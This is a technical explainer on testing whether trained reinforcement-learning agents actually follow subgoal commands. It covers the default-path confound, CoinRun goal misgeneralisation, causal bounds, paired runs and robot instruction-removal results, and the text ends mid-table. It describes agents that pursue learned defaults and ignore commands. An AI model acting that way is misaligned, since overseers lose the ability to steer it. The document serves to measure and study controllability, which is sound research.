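# Controlling for an agent's default path when testing whether it follows subgoals

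## How an agent can pass a subgoal test without obeying

In a subgoal test, an experimenter commands a trained agent to visit an intermediate place, or bring about an intermediate event, and watches whether it does so on the way to whatever it learned to pursue in training. Researchers use these tests to find out whether people can still steer an agent after training. But the agent may have been heading through the commanded place anyway, in which case its arrival there is no evidence that the command had any effect.

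Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The *agent* is whatever acts, such as a character in a game or a robot arm. Its *policy* is the rule that gives a probability for each available action, based on what the agent has observed so far. Running the policy from a starting state produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions up to the end of the run. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a goal as a second input, so it can be given a command, which an ordinary policy cannot. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which a goal is drawn at the start of each run and the policy then generates a trajectory meant to reach it.

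The formal definition of a goal-conditioned policy allows the policy to ignore its goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) writes such a policy as π(h, ψ), where h is the history so far, ψ is the requested goal, and the output is a probability distribution over actions. A policy with π(h, ψ) = π(h, ψ′) for every history and every pair of goals fits this definition, even though the goal has no effect on how it acts. Plenty of policies do respond to their goals. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reversing the direction fed to fixed navigation policies cut their success from 45.8 to 0.2 per cent. But it takes an experiment to find out whether an agent responds to its goals, because having an input for them doesn't show that it does.

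An agent's *terminal objective* is what it was trained to achieve and what it pursues when it gets no further command. A *subgoal* is an intermediate state or event that an outside party commands the agent to bring about. A *commanded run* starts the agent from a given state with the subgoal command, and a *baseline run* starts the same agent from the same state without it. The agent's *default path* is what it does in baseline runs.

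### Why anyone commands a detour

Training rewards an agent for reaching its terminal objective. A detour adds no reward and delays the final one, so there is reason to expect a trained agent to ignore a command that slows it down. Lee (2022) raises this concern in *A Fully Controllable Agent in the Path Planning using Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, noting that an agent can ignore subgoals that get in the way of the final goal, and proposes a fully controllable agent as a remedy.

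Lee (2022) had already run into this problem in *Learning user-defined sub-goals using memory editing in reinforcement learning*. To confirm that an agent behaves differently with subgoals than without them, Lee trained one to cross a two-dimensional grid, then set three user-chosen subgoals between the start and the target. The agent passed through most of them but missed some of the harder ones. Lee explains that its task was to reach the target, so it had no need to zig-zag or go back a long way. In a second environment, with keys and doors, the agent sometimes ignored subgoals entirely.

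A subgoal is informative when it conflicts at least slightly with the terminal objective, but the subgoals that are easiest to find do not. Reinforcement learning researchers often take subgoals from the agent's own past trajectories. One such method, hindsight experience replay, treats places the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals, and Lee attributes its success to those subgoals lying on the route to the final goal. This is a sensible way to train an agent, but test subgoals chosen the same way will be places the agent was going to reach anyway.

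### A grid with one shortest path

For example, suppose an agent moves through an 11 by 11 grid with no walls and coordinates from 0 to 10 in each direction. Each step takes it one square up, down, left or right. It starts at (0,5), and its terminal goal is at (10,5), on the same row at the opposite edge. The only shortest route is ten steps straight along row 5, because any step up or down needs a second step to undo it. An agent that has learned its task well will take that route every time.

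Suppose the agent is told to pass through a subgoal on its way to the terminal goal. Subgoal A is the square (5,5), halfway along row 5, and subgoal B is (5,8), three squares off the row. Going through A adds no steps, because the agent reaches it on the fifth step of the route it would have taken anyway. Going through B takes at least sixteen steps instead of ten, with eight to reach B and eight more to reach the terminal goal.

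| Agent | Reaches A (5,5) | Reaches B (5,8) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf to commands | 100% | 0% |
| Obeys every command | 100% | 100% |
| Obeys only commands that cost no extra steps | 100% | 0% |

An experimenter who tests with A alone gets a perfect score from all three agents. Each agent did reach the square, but the score is no evidence that the command played any part. A success on A is equally likely whether the agent is deaf or obedient, so observing one leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged. Suppose, however, that an obedient agent with slightly unsteady steering reaches B in 90 runs out of 100, and an equally unsteady deaf one reaches it by accident in 2. A single success on B then multiplies the odds in favour of obedience by 45.

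The literature has no settled name for the error of crediting a command with an outcome that the agent's default path would have produced anyway. "Default-path confound" describes it plainly.

The table also shows that B cannot distinguish the deaf agent from one that obeys only when it gives up nothing by doing so, because in this grid every subgoal that can be followed without giving anything up lies on the default path. For many purposes this hardly matters, since an agent that obeys only then is not under much control. Still, failing B does not show that an agent never responds to commands.

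The confound is easier to spot when the score is a suspicious 100 per cent than when only some of the subgoals lie on the default path. A deaf agent given ten different subgoals, seven of them on its default path along row 5, scores 70 per cent and appears to obey most of the time. The default path can also vary between runs. If the start and the terminal goal are in opposite corners of the grid, there are 184,756 shortest routes between them, and a deaf agent that picks one at random for each run passes through the centre square in about 34 per cent of runs. An experimenter who had commanded the agent to visit the centre square might well report this as weak but real compliance.

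### CoinRun

Something similar happened in a well-known experiment with CoinRun, though the experiment's designers set it up on purpose and were studying something else. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, to measure how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin sits at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Only the coin brings reward. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

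Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so seeking the coin and simply going right earned the same reward, and watching the agent in training levels could not have shown which it was doing. They then put the coin at random, reachable positions. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often went past it to the end of the level.

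A later version of the paper calls this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. In that version, Koch and colleagues also gave the levels an end wall that the character could pass through. An agent that had learned to reach the wall should have stopped there, but this one kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it got that far.

An agent like this can often pick up a coin it is not looking for. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained their own agent on the same scale and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A scripted policy that had learned nothing, and cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, collected the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. Without that comparison, the trained agent's result would suggest that it seeks coins, but not very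 reliably.

Moving right was enough to produce nearly all of the apparent coin-seeking. The remaining gap of 3.63 percentage points is probably not due to chance, since with 50,000 levels for each policy the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it survived long enough to bump into more coins. Their recordings support this. In one, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. Their paper promotes a proprietary algorithm, and they note that their success rate is quite different from the earlier one because the two groups used different baselines, so the 59 per cent figure should not be assumed to hold for other agents. The comparison with the scripted policy doesn't depend on the algorithm, but it is a rough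 control because the script is a different agent. A closer control would run the trained agent through the same levels without the coin and count how often it crosses the spot where the coin had been.

Later work further supports the reading that contact with the coin was accidental. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a better-trained one for help when it was unsure, over 1,000 different levels. With the methods based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action, it asked mostly at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely at the coin itself. They also trained two separate systems to decide when to ask for help. The one that used the raw image asked 11.4 per cent of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. The one that used the agent's internal features asked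 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent, apparently because it was responding to ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If they are right, the 59 per cent in the other experiment could have come from an agent that had no representation of the coin.

### What carries over to commands

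The CoinRun agent's designers rewarded it for reaching the coin, but its policy had no input through which anyone could ask it to do so. An agent that runs past the coin is therefore not disobeying. The experiment tests what training instilled, whereas a subgoal test checks whether an instruction can override that training. In both, an observer sees where the agent ends up and has to work out why it went there, and the agent's default path may be enough to explain it. The training levels correspond to subgoal A. The randomised levels mix A's and B's, which is why they gave a middling score.

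The remedies also differ. More varied training fixes the CoinRun failure. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could find them anywhere. Someone testing whether an existing agent takes commands has to fix the test instead, because retraining would replace the agent under test with a different one.

CoinRun also puts some strain on the definition of a terminal objective, which combines what an agent was trained to achieve with what it pursues when left alone. These are the same in the 11 by 11 grid but differ in CoinRun, where an experimenter who inferred the default path from the reward would have wrongly predicted a path to the coin. Default behaviour can be hard to infer from the reward in other environments too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown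 and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never met in training. The choices were fairly orderly, in that a single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the others. But the order did not simply follow the latest reward. Shape usually counted for more than colour, and preferences from the first stage survived the second. An agent's default behaviour depends on its whole training history, so it is safer to observe it than to infer it from the reward.

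Checking an agent's default behaviour can be very simple. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) studied a maze agent whose reward in training, a piece of cheese, had tended to lie towards the top right corner. When they removed the cheese, the agent's probability of moving up was still over 80 per cent, which is consistent with a habit of heading for that corner. This result covers only the next step from one position in one maze, not a whole run, but like a baseline run it shows the behaviour continuing without the thing that was supposed to guide it. Language instructions can be just as dispensable. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a robot policy completed 61 to 64 per cent of one set of tasks under unreadable instructions.

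### The parts of a controlled test

To avoid the confound, the experimenter first records a baseline by running the agent from the chosen starting state with no subgoal command and noting where it goes. If the agent or its environment behaves randomly, the experimenter repeats this run several times.

The subgoal is then placed off that recorded path, as B is. This creates a new ambiguity, since an agent that never reaches B may be ignoring the command or may be unable to carry it out. If training always began at (0,5), the agent may never have learned what to do on row 8. The same question arises in work on goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates "distinguishing" levels, where the true goal and a substitute for it require different behaviour, from "non-distinguishing" ones, where they don't. It then checks that a policy with a poor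 score on distinguishing levels is competently pursuing the substitute rather than simply acting incompetently. The equivalent check for the grid is whether the agent can reach (5,8) under at least one condition.

Recording only whether the agent reaches the subgoal is also too coarse. An agent that leaves row 5, climbs to (5,7) and turns back fails to reach B, as does the deaf agent that never leaves the row, but only the first did anything unusual after the command. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to measure how far the commanded path diverges from the default one and compare that with how much baseline runs differ from each other.

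The last step is to set a scoring rule for runs like that one. The rule has to cover how to score a climb to (5,7), and whether an agent that starts towards B and then gives up has complied a little or not at all. Experimenters should set the rule before the commanded runs, when they don't yet know which choice would make the agent look better.

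## Defining compliance that the command caused

A controlled subgoal test estimates how much a command changes an agent's chance of reaching the subgoal. This requires both the *commanded reach rate*, p1, which is the share of commanded runs that meet the subgoal, and the *default reach rate*, p0, which is the share of baseline runs that meet it. A test with no baseline yields only p1, and treating p1 as a measure of obedience is the default-path confound. Economists and epidemiologists face the same problem with people, some of whom would have enlisted or quit smoking without prompting. Their method applies to agents with few changes.

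### Four types of run

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, sorted people into four types by what each would do under each of two assignments. *Labour by Design* (2022) illustrates the types with a draft lottery. Always-takers volunteer for military service whether or not the lottery makes them eligible for the draft, and never-takers avoid serving either way. Compliers serve only if they are eligible, and defiers, if there are any, serve only if they are not.

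The same types describe an agent's runs, with a command replacing the lottery and arrival at the subgoal replacing military service.

| Type of run | With the command | Without the command | Name in economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-way | Reaches | Reaches | Always-taker |
| Command-only | Reaches | Misses | Complier |
| Baseline-only | Misses | Reaches | Defier |
| Never | Misses | Misses | Never-taker |

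These types apply to runs, so one agent can produce all four. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) notes that the split is a definition, given that each individual's response to each assignment is fixed. An agent that picks its actions partly at random has a fixed response only once its random draws are also fixed, so a "run" in the table means a starting state together with one set of random draws. This makes the types harder for an experimenter to count.

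A commanded run that reaches the subgoal is either an either-way run or a command-only run, and watching it won't reveal which. So p1 is the sum of those two shares, and the confound consists in counting the either-way runs as obedience. The default reach rate is also a sum, of the either-way and baseline-only shares. Subtracting one from the other cancels the either-way runs:

p1 − p0 = command-only share − baseline-only share

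This difference is the *excess compliance*, the net rise in the reach rate that the command causes. A command that brings the agent to the subgoal in 30 per cent of runs and keeps it away in another 10 per cent has the same excess compliance as one that brings it there in 20 per cent and never keeps it away.

### Measures that need only the two rates

Suppose 90 per cent of commanded runs and 70 per cent of baseline runs reach the subgoal. The excess compliance is then 0.20.

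The share of command-only runs is harder to get at. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls it the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, because in those runs the arrival would not have happened without the command and does happen with it. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes it as the chance that a randomly selected individual is a "responder". Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, proved that two experimental rates confine this share to a range:

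max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ command-only share ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

The lower bound follows from the subtraction above, since the command-only share must be at least the excess. The upper bound holds because command-only runs reach the subgoal when commanded, so their share can't exceed p1, and miss it otherwise, so their share can't exceed 1 − p0. In the example, the range is 0.20 to 0.30. At 0.20, 70 runs in 100 are either-way, 20 are command-only and 10 are never runs. At 0.30, 60 are either-way, 30 are command-only and 10 are baseline-only. Both mixtures give exactly 90 per cent with the command and 70 per cent without it, so measuring these rates more precisely would not help to distinguish the mixtures.

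Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, give a smaller case of the same ambiguity. A doctor has six patients who smoke and offers to pay three of them, chosen at random, if they quit. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the other three. These rates fit a group in which the offer would get two of the six to quit and discourage nobody. They also fit a group in which it would get four to quit and lead the other two, who would have quit without it, to keep smoking. Christy and Kowalski argue that the random assignment provides some evidence about which is true, since the first group would produce the observed result in 8 of the 20 possible assignments and the second in 12. They describe this kind of evidence as weak.

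Excess compliance also has a ceiling that depends on the default path. With p0 at 0.70, an agent that obeyed every command would have an excess of only 0.30. The *converted share* corrects for this by dividing the excess by the room there was for it:

(p1 − p0) / (1 − p0) = 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

The formula estimates how often the command succeeds among runs that would otherwise have missed the subgoal. Epidemiologists call it the relative difference, and psychologists who study causal judgment call it causal power. Tian and Pearl show that this interpretation requires monotonicity, which here means that no run is baseline-only, reaching the subgoal only without the command. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00.

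Monotonicity is often reasonable for a draft lottery, because few people would enlist only if they were not called up. It is less safe for agents. An extra instruction may distract a language model from a task that would have taken it through the subgoal anyway, and a robot that sets off early towards a subgoal may get stuck on something its usual route avoids. Splitting the runs into groups can sometimes show that the assumption fails. Suppose half the runs start on the left of a map, where p0 is 0.40 and p1 is 0.90, and half on the right, where p0 is 1.00 and p1 is 0.90. The overall rates are still 0.70 and 0.90. But every run on the right would reach the subgoal without the command, so the command can only prevent some of them from doing so. Bounding each half separately puts the command-only share between 0.25 and 0.30, which means at least 5 per cent of all runs must be baseline-only.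 *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) applies the same principle, using partial knowledge of the causal structure to rule out some of the mixtures and tighten the bounds.

We can also ask how likely it is that the command made the difference in a particular successful run. Out of 100 commanded runs, 90 arrive, and between 20 and 30 of those are command-only, so the probability is between 22 and 33 per cent. Tian and Pearl call this the *probability of necessity*. Their example is an invented lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 people in 1,000 died with the drug and 14 without it. Based on the trial alone, the probability that the drug was to blame can be as low as 12.5 per cent. Among people who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 takers died and 28 in 1,000 non-takers did. Together, the two sets of figures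 imply that everyone who would have died without the drug was among those who avoided it, so the drug certainly killed this man.

Figures from a controlled test of an agent apply to runs in which the experimenter decided when to issue the command. Users may well ask an agent to go somewhere because they can see it heading that way. The command could then cause a much smaller share of their successes than it did in the test.

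### One hundred pairs

Unlike the doctor, an evaluator with a simulator can put the same case through both conditions. Suppose the evaluator makes 100 pairs of runs. The two runs in a pair share a starting state and a *random seed*, the number from which a program generates all its random draws, but only one gets the command.

| | Baseline run reaches | Baseline run misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
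| Commanded run reaches | 65 | 25 | 90 |
| Commanded run misses | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The usual test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs whose two runs disagree. In 25 of these 30 pairs, only the commanded run arrived, and in the other 5, only the baseline run did. If the command made no difference to the reach rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that only the commanded run arrived in 25 or more of the 30 pairs would be about 0.00016. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0003.

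It is therefore very hard to attribute the result to chance. The size of the effect is less certain, since the excess is 20 percentage points with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 30.

McNemar's test also shows the problem with a p0 close to 1. The evidence for obedience comes from pairs in which the baseline run misses the subgoal, and if p0 is exactly 1, there are no such pairs. A fully obedient agent and one that ignores the command then both have a p1 of 1 and an excess of 0, and the converted share is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. This is the case for subgoal A in the grid. More runs would not help to distinguish the two agents, because p0 and p1 are the same for both. The test could only detect a command that drives the agent away from the subgoal.

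If p0 is slightly below 1, more runs help, but slowly. Even when every disagreement favours the command, McNemar's test needs six of them to bring the two-sided p-value below 0.05. A perfectly obedient agent would need about 600 pairs of runs to produce six disagreements if p0 is 0.99, and about 6,000 if p0 is 0.999. Those six would also be cases in which the agent had slipped or taken an unusual route, and it might respond to commands differently in ordinary runs.

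How close p0 is to 1 depends partly on which event the experimenter counts. In a puck-pushing task in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reversing the direction given to the robot's policy cut its success at moving the puck to the goal from 35.9 to 2.9 per cent, but the robot still touched the puck frequently. An experimenter who used touching the puck as the subgoal would have seen a much smaller effect from the same policy.

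### What a shared seed settles

The two rates left the command-only share somewhere between 0.20 and 0.30. In the table, only the commanded run arrived in 25 pairs in 100, but that number depends on how the two runs in a pair share their randomness, which the experimenter could have arranged differently.

Suppose the baseline run and the commanded run in each pair share one random number between 0 and 1, and the baseline run arrives whenever that number is below 0.7. If the commanded run arrives whenever the number is below 0.9, then only the commanded run arrives in 20 pairs out of 100, and there are no pairs in which only the baseline run arrives. If the commanded run instead arrives whenever the number is above 0.1, those counts become 30 and 10. Under both rules, baseline runs arrive 70 per cent of the time and commanded runs 90 per cent.

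If the runs in each pair shared no randomness, multiplying the rates would give expected counts of 63 pairs in which both arrive, 27 command-only, 7 baseline-only and 3 in which neither does. The counts in the table are close to these, so the shared seed may have had almost no effect. Reporting the 25 command-only pairs without the 5 baseline-only pairs would also be a mistake, because an agent that ignores the command but reaches the subgoal 70 per cent of the time would give about 21 of each in 100 pairs with unshared randomness.

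Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that this difficulty is general and remains even for someone who knows every probability in the system. In their example, an event has four possible outcomes, and an intervention changes their probabilities as follows.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
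| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred before the intervention. A program can sample from these probabilities by laying the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picking the one where a random number falls. If the program lists them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same random number gives outcome 3 after the intervention. If it lists them as 1, 2, 4, 3, the number gives outcome 4. The order is an arbitrary programming choice, and data can't determine which order is right. The change from outcome 2 to outcome 3 is also strange, because the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before.

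Oberst and Sontag propose a rule against such answers, which they call *counterfactual stability*. If outcome i occurred, outcome j can replace it under the intervention only if the intervention multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. The Gumbel-max sampling method obeys this rule. For each outcome, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise value g = −log(−log u), and adds g to the logarithm of the outcome's probability. It then picks the outcome with the largest total. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To find what would have happened under other probabilities, the program keeps the noise values, swaps in the new probabilities and picks again.

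Suppose that on its first move in the 11 by 11 grid, an agent without a command goes right with probability 0.90, up with 0.05, down with 0.03 and left with 0.02. A command to visit subgoal B, three rows up, changes the probabilities of right and up to 0.60 and 0.35. If the runs with and without the command share Gumbel noise, a baseline run that went up would still go up under the command, because that option gained the most, while one that went right might switch. The first moves then match in about 69 per cent of pairs, against 56 per cent with separate noise, so more of the remaining differences come from the command.

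Oberst and Sontag tried the method on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, to estimate how a learned treatment policy would have done in place of the one actually used. Each replayed history matched the original until the two policies first chose different treatments. The replays picked out about 10 per cent of the patients as having died when, according to the learned model of the disease, they would probably have lived under the new policy. In fact the new policy was worse. The model left out blood glucose, so it predicted a quick discharge for a patient whose treatment had stopped while their glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag suggest using the replays to choose cases for an expert to examine, and paired agent runs are useful in the same way.

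The method extends to language models, which write by sampling one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies Gumbel-max sampling to each token, which takes little extra memory. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the technique to produce altered versions of student writing. It records the noise behind the original text, changes the model's input and replays the noise on the new probabilities. An evaluator could do the same with a language-model agent, with the command as the change to the input.

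Whatever the method, the pairing weakens once the two runs diverge. On its way to B, an agent that moves up first and then right is at (2,8) after five steps, while the agent in the baseline run is at (5,5). The sixth random draw then decides a move from a different square in each run, so it is no longer clear what it means for the two to have the same luck. In text, one extra word at the start of a reply can shift everything after it by one position, so the noise recorded for the seventh token affects a different choice. Many simulators worsen the mismatch by drawing extra random numbers when certain events occur, such as an obstacle coming into view. The two runs then stop using the same numbers at all. Giving the agent and its environment separate random streams, indexed by time step, prevents this last problem but not the others.

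Shared seeds are still worth using because they often make the estimate of excess compliance less noisy. They don't change its expected value, because each run considered alone still follows the right probabilities. If the simulator always behaves the same way for a given seed, shared seeds also test whether the agent ignores the command entirely. When the command has no effect on the policy's probabilities, the two runs will be identical at every step, so any difference shows that the command had some effect on the agent's choices, though it may be trivial. But an experimenter who reports the 25 as a count of command-only runs should say how the runs shared their randomness, because another method could give a different count.

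### Subtracting success at other goals

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) define a related measure, *goal sensitivity*, in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*. It is the agent's score for reaching a goal when aiming at that goal, minus its score for reaching the same goal when aiming at one picked at random, averaged over all goals. A policy that ignores its goals has a sensitivity of zero.

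How much the subtraction matters depends on what counts as reaching a goal. Take the deaf agent that walks along row 5, and let each of the grid's 121 squares be a goal in turn. If the agent has to be on the goal square at exactly step 10, it succeeds for one goal in 121. Every agent is on exactly one square at that step, so this chance score is the same for every policy, and Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that under this rule goal sensitivity is the ordinary score minus a constant. If the agent only has to pass through the goal square within ten steps, the deaf agent succeeds for ten goals, or 8.3 per cent of them. Its sensitivity is still zero, but the amount to subtract now depends on how many different squares the agent visits. Most subgoal tests count passing through, so a fixed correction for chance isn't enough for them.

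Goal sensitivity and excess compliance can disagree, because goal sensitivity compares what an agent does under different commands, while excess compliance compares what it does with and without a command. Suppose an agent goes through A when told to visit A and when told nothing, but misses A when told to visit B. Its excess compliance at A is zero, but its goal sensitivity at A is the maximum, because it reaches A under one command and not the other. This shows that the goal input affects the agent's behavior, but an agent that obeyed the command for B and ignored the command for A would get the same score.

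An agent can also have positive excess compliance but zero goal sensitivity. Suppose that any command makes the agent leave row 5 and wander about the grid. It will sometimes reach B, which it never does in baseline runs, so its excess compliance at B is positive. It would reach B just as often if told to go somewhere else, so its goal sensitivity is zero. Excess compliance measures every effect of issuing the command, including those unrelated to its content, so an experimenter who cares about the content also needs a contrast command.

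*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses "goal sensitivity" in a second sense, to mean how much a policy's next action changes when its goal input changes slightly. Across several training methods, sensitivity shifted from the goal towards the agent's current state as the training horizon increased. That could help explain why some agents barely respond to commands, but the measure covers single actions and doesn't show whether the agent makes progress towards the goal.

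### Agents that were going there anyway

Excess compliance is arguably unfair to an obedient agent. If the agent was already heading for the subgoal, it gets no credit for doing what it was told, even if it would have gone out of its way to reach the subgoal otherwise.

An evaluation should leave out such a run instead of counting it for or against the agent, because the run, like a success on subgoal A, is no evidence either way. *Instrumental Variables* makes a similar point about always-takers. Nobody observes them without the treatment, so any estimate of its effect on them has to be extrapolated from other people. Similarly, a claim that this agent would have gone out of its way has to rest on runs in which it needed to.

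The objection does apply to a careless reading of the excess. An experimenter who concludes from an excess of 0.20 that the agent obeys a fifth of the time has counted the either-way runs as disobedience. In the table of pairs, excluding the 70 in which the baseline run arrived leaves 30, and the commanded run arrived in 25 of those, or 83 per cent. The converted share, which needs no pairing, is 67 per cent, the lowest figure that the two rates allow. Either figure is better than 20 per cent for describing how often the agent obeys when obeying makes a difference.

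The experimenter should decide which pairs to exclude by looking only at the baseline runs, because excluding pairs based on the commanded run would be choosing the data by the result. Alongside the 83 per cent, the report should also include the 5 pairs in which only the baseline run arrived, because in those the agent missed a place it would have reached without the command.

These choices matter much less when the agent rarely goes near the subgoal by default. The obedient but unsteady agent sent to B earlier has a p1 of 0.90 and, with its deaf counterpart's rate as the baseline, a p0 of 0.02. Its excess compliance is therefore 0.88, its command-only share is between 0.88 and 0.90, and its converted share is just under 0.90.

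## Recording what the agent does without the command

An experimenter can measure the default reach rate in five steps.

1. Save the starting state, including everything that can change during a run, and reload it before each run.
2. Remove the subgoal command and change nothing else. The time limit should match that of the commanded runs, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to wander into the subgoal.
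3. Run the agent many times with different random seeds.
4. Store every state and action, along with the seed.
5. For each state, calculate the share of runs that visited it at least once.

The last step produces a map of default reach rates. In the 11 by 11 grid, one batch of baseline runs gives p0 for all 121 squares, so the experimenter can check the map before placing the subgoal. An experimenter who recorded only whether the agent reached (5,8) would have to repeat the runs to find p0 for (5,7).

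The map should count runs, not time steps. If 99 runs take ten steps each and the agent gets stuck on one square for 1,000 steps in another run, that square accounts for about half of all steps, even though the agent visited it in only 1 per cent of runs. The 1 per cent is the figure to compare with the commanded reach rate. In a continuous space, an agent almost never reaches exactly the same point twice, so the experimenter has to draw a region around the subgoal and count the runs that enter it.

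Saving the starting state is easy in a gridworld but can be hard elsewhere. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. The paper notes that it is hard to return an agent to exactly the same state in a game not designed as a benchmark. Loading each task also took a lot of time and resources, and the results for commercial games use one run per task for each trained agent. That is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of tasks, but one run provides very little information about p0 for any single task. Evaluations of the successor agent in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) started from saved checkpoints.

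### How many baseline runs

If the agent or its environment behaves randomly, each run is a single draw from a distribution of default paths. For example, the deaf agent that crosses the grid from corner to corner by a random shortest route passes through the centre square about 34 per cent of the time. One baseline run misses the centre 66 per cent of the time, and five runs in a row all miss it about 12 per cent of the time. An experimenter who saw five misses might well choose the centre as the subgoal, even though the agent often passes through it without the command.

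If the true default reach rate is p, the chance of missing in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

| Baseline runs, none reaching the subgoal | Exact upper limit on p0 | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
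| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The number of baseline runs needed depends on how often the agent reaches the subgoal when commanded. If it does so in 90 per cent of commanded runs, 100 baseline runs without a hit are enough, because a p0 of 3 per cent would barely change the result. If it does so in only 5 per cent of commanded runs, the default path could still explain more than half of its successes, even with no hits in 100 baseline runs.

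The 3/n rule assumes independent runs. A deterministic agent in a deterministic environment repeats the same trajectory, so 100 runs contain no more information than one. In that case the experimenter can vary the starting state slightly, and the limit then applies to that range of starting states.

The rule also assumes that the experimenter chose the subgoal before seeing the runs. A square with a true p0 of 1 per cent has about a 37 per cent chance of going unvisited in 100 runs, so an experimenter who picks a square because no run visited it will often pick one that the agent does sometimes visit. The experimenter can solve this by doing a fresh batch of baseline runs for the chosen square.

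### Four ways to take the command away

Step 2 is difficult because most agents that take commands were always given one during training. The experimenter can leave the command input empty, fill it with something neutral, give only the terminal goal, or train a separate policy that has no command input.

An empty input may be unlike anything the agent has encountered, so what it does next could be a reaction to the blank rather than its default behaviour. Some agents have no blank command. If the command is a pair of coordinates, for instance, setting both to zero is itself a command to go to square (0,0). Neutral filler avoids an empty slot, but it is hard to be sure that a given filler means nothing to the agent.

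Where possible, the best baseline is to give the agent only its terminal goal. An agent that normally takes a destination can get "go to (10,5)" in baseline runs and "go to (10,5) by way of (5,8)" in commanded runs. The same agent is then tested in both conditions, and the baseline input is familiar to it. This doesn't work for a robot that gets its whole task from one sentence, because removing the sentence also removes its objective.

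A policy trained without commands never receives an unfamiliar input. But it is a different agent from the one under test, which may behave differently. Its behaviour only shows how far an agent could get in these scenes without commands.

### Robots without their instructions

The best evidence on how much these choices matter comes from robotics. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Many researchers test such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are identical to its training tasks except for tiny shifts in where the objects start.

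In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three published models on LIBERO with and without the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model with instructions and another without. The table gives success rates in per cent for LIBERO's four suites of tasks.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
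| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed at test | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | Removed at test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 | 51.7 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
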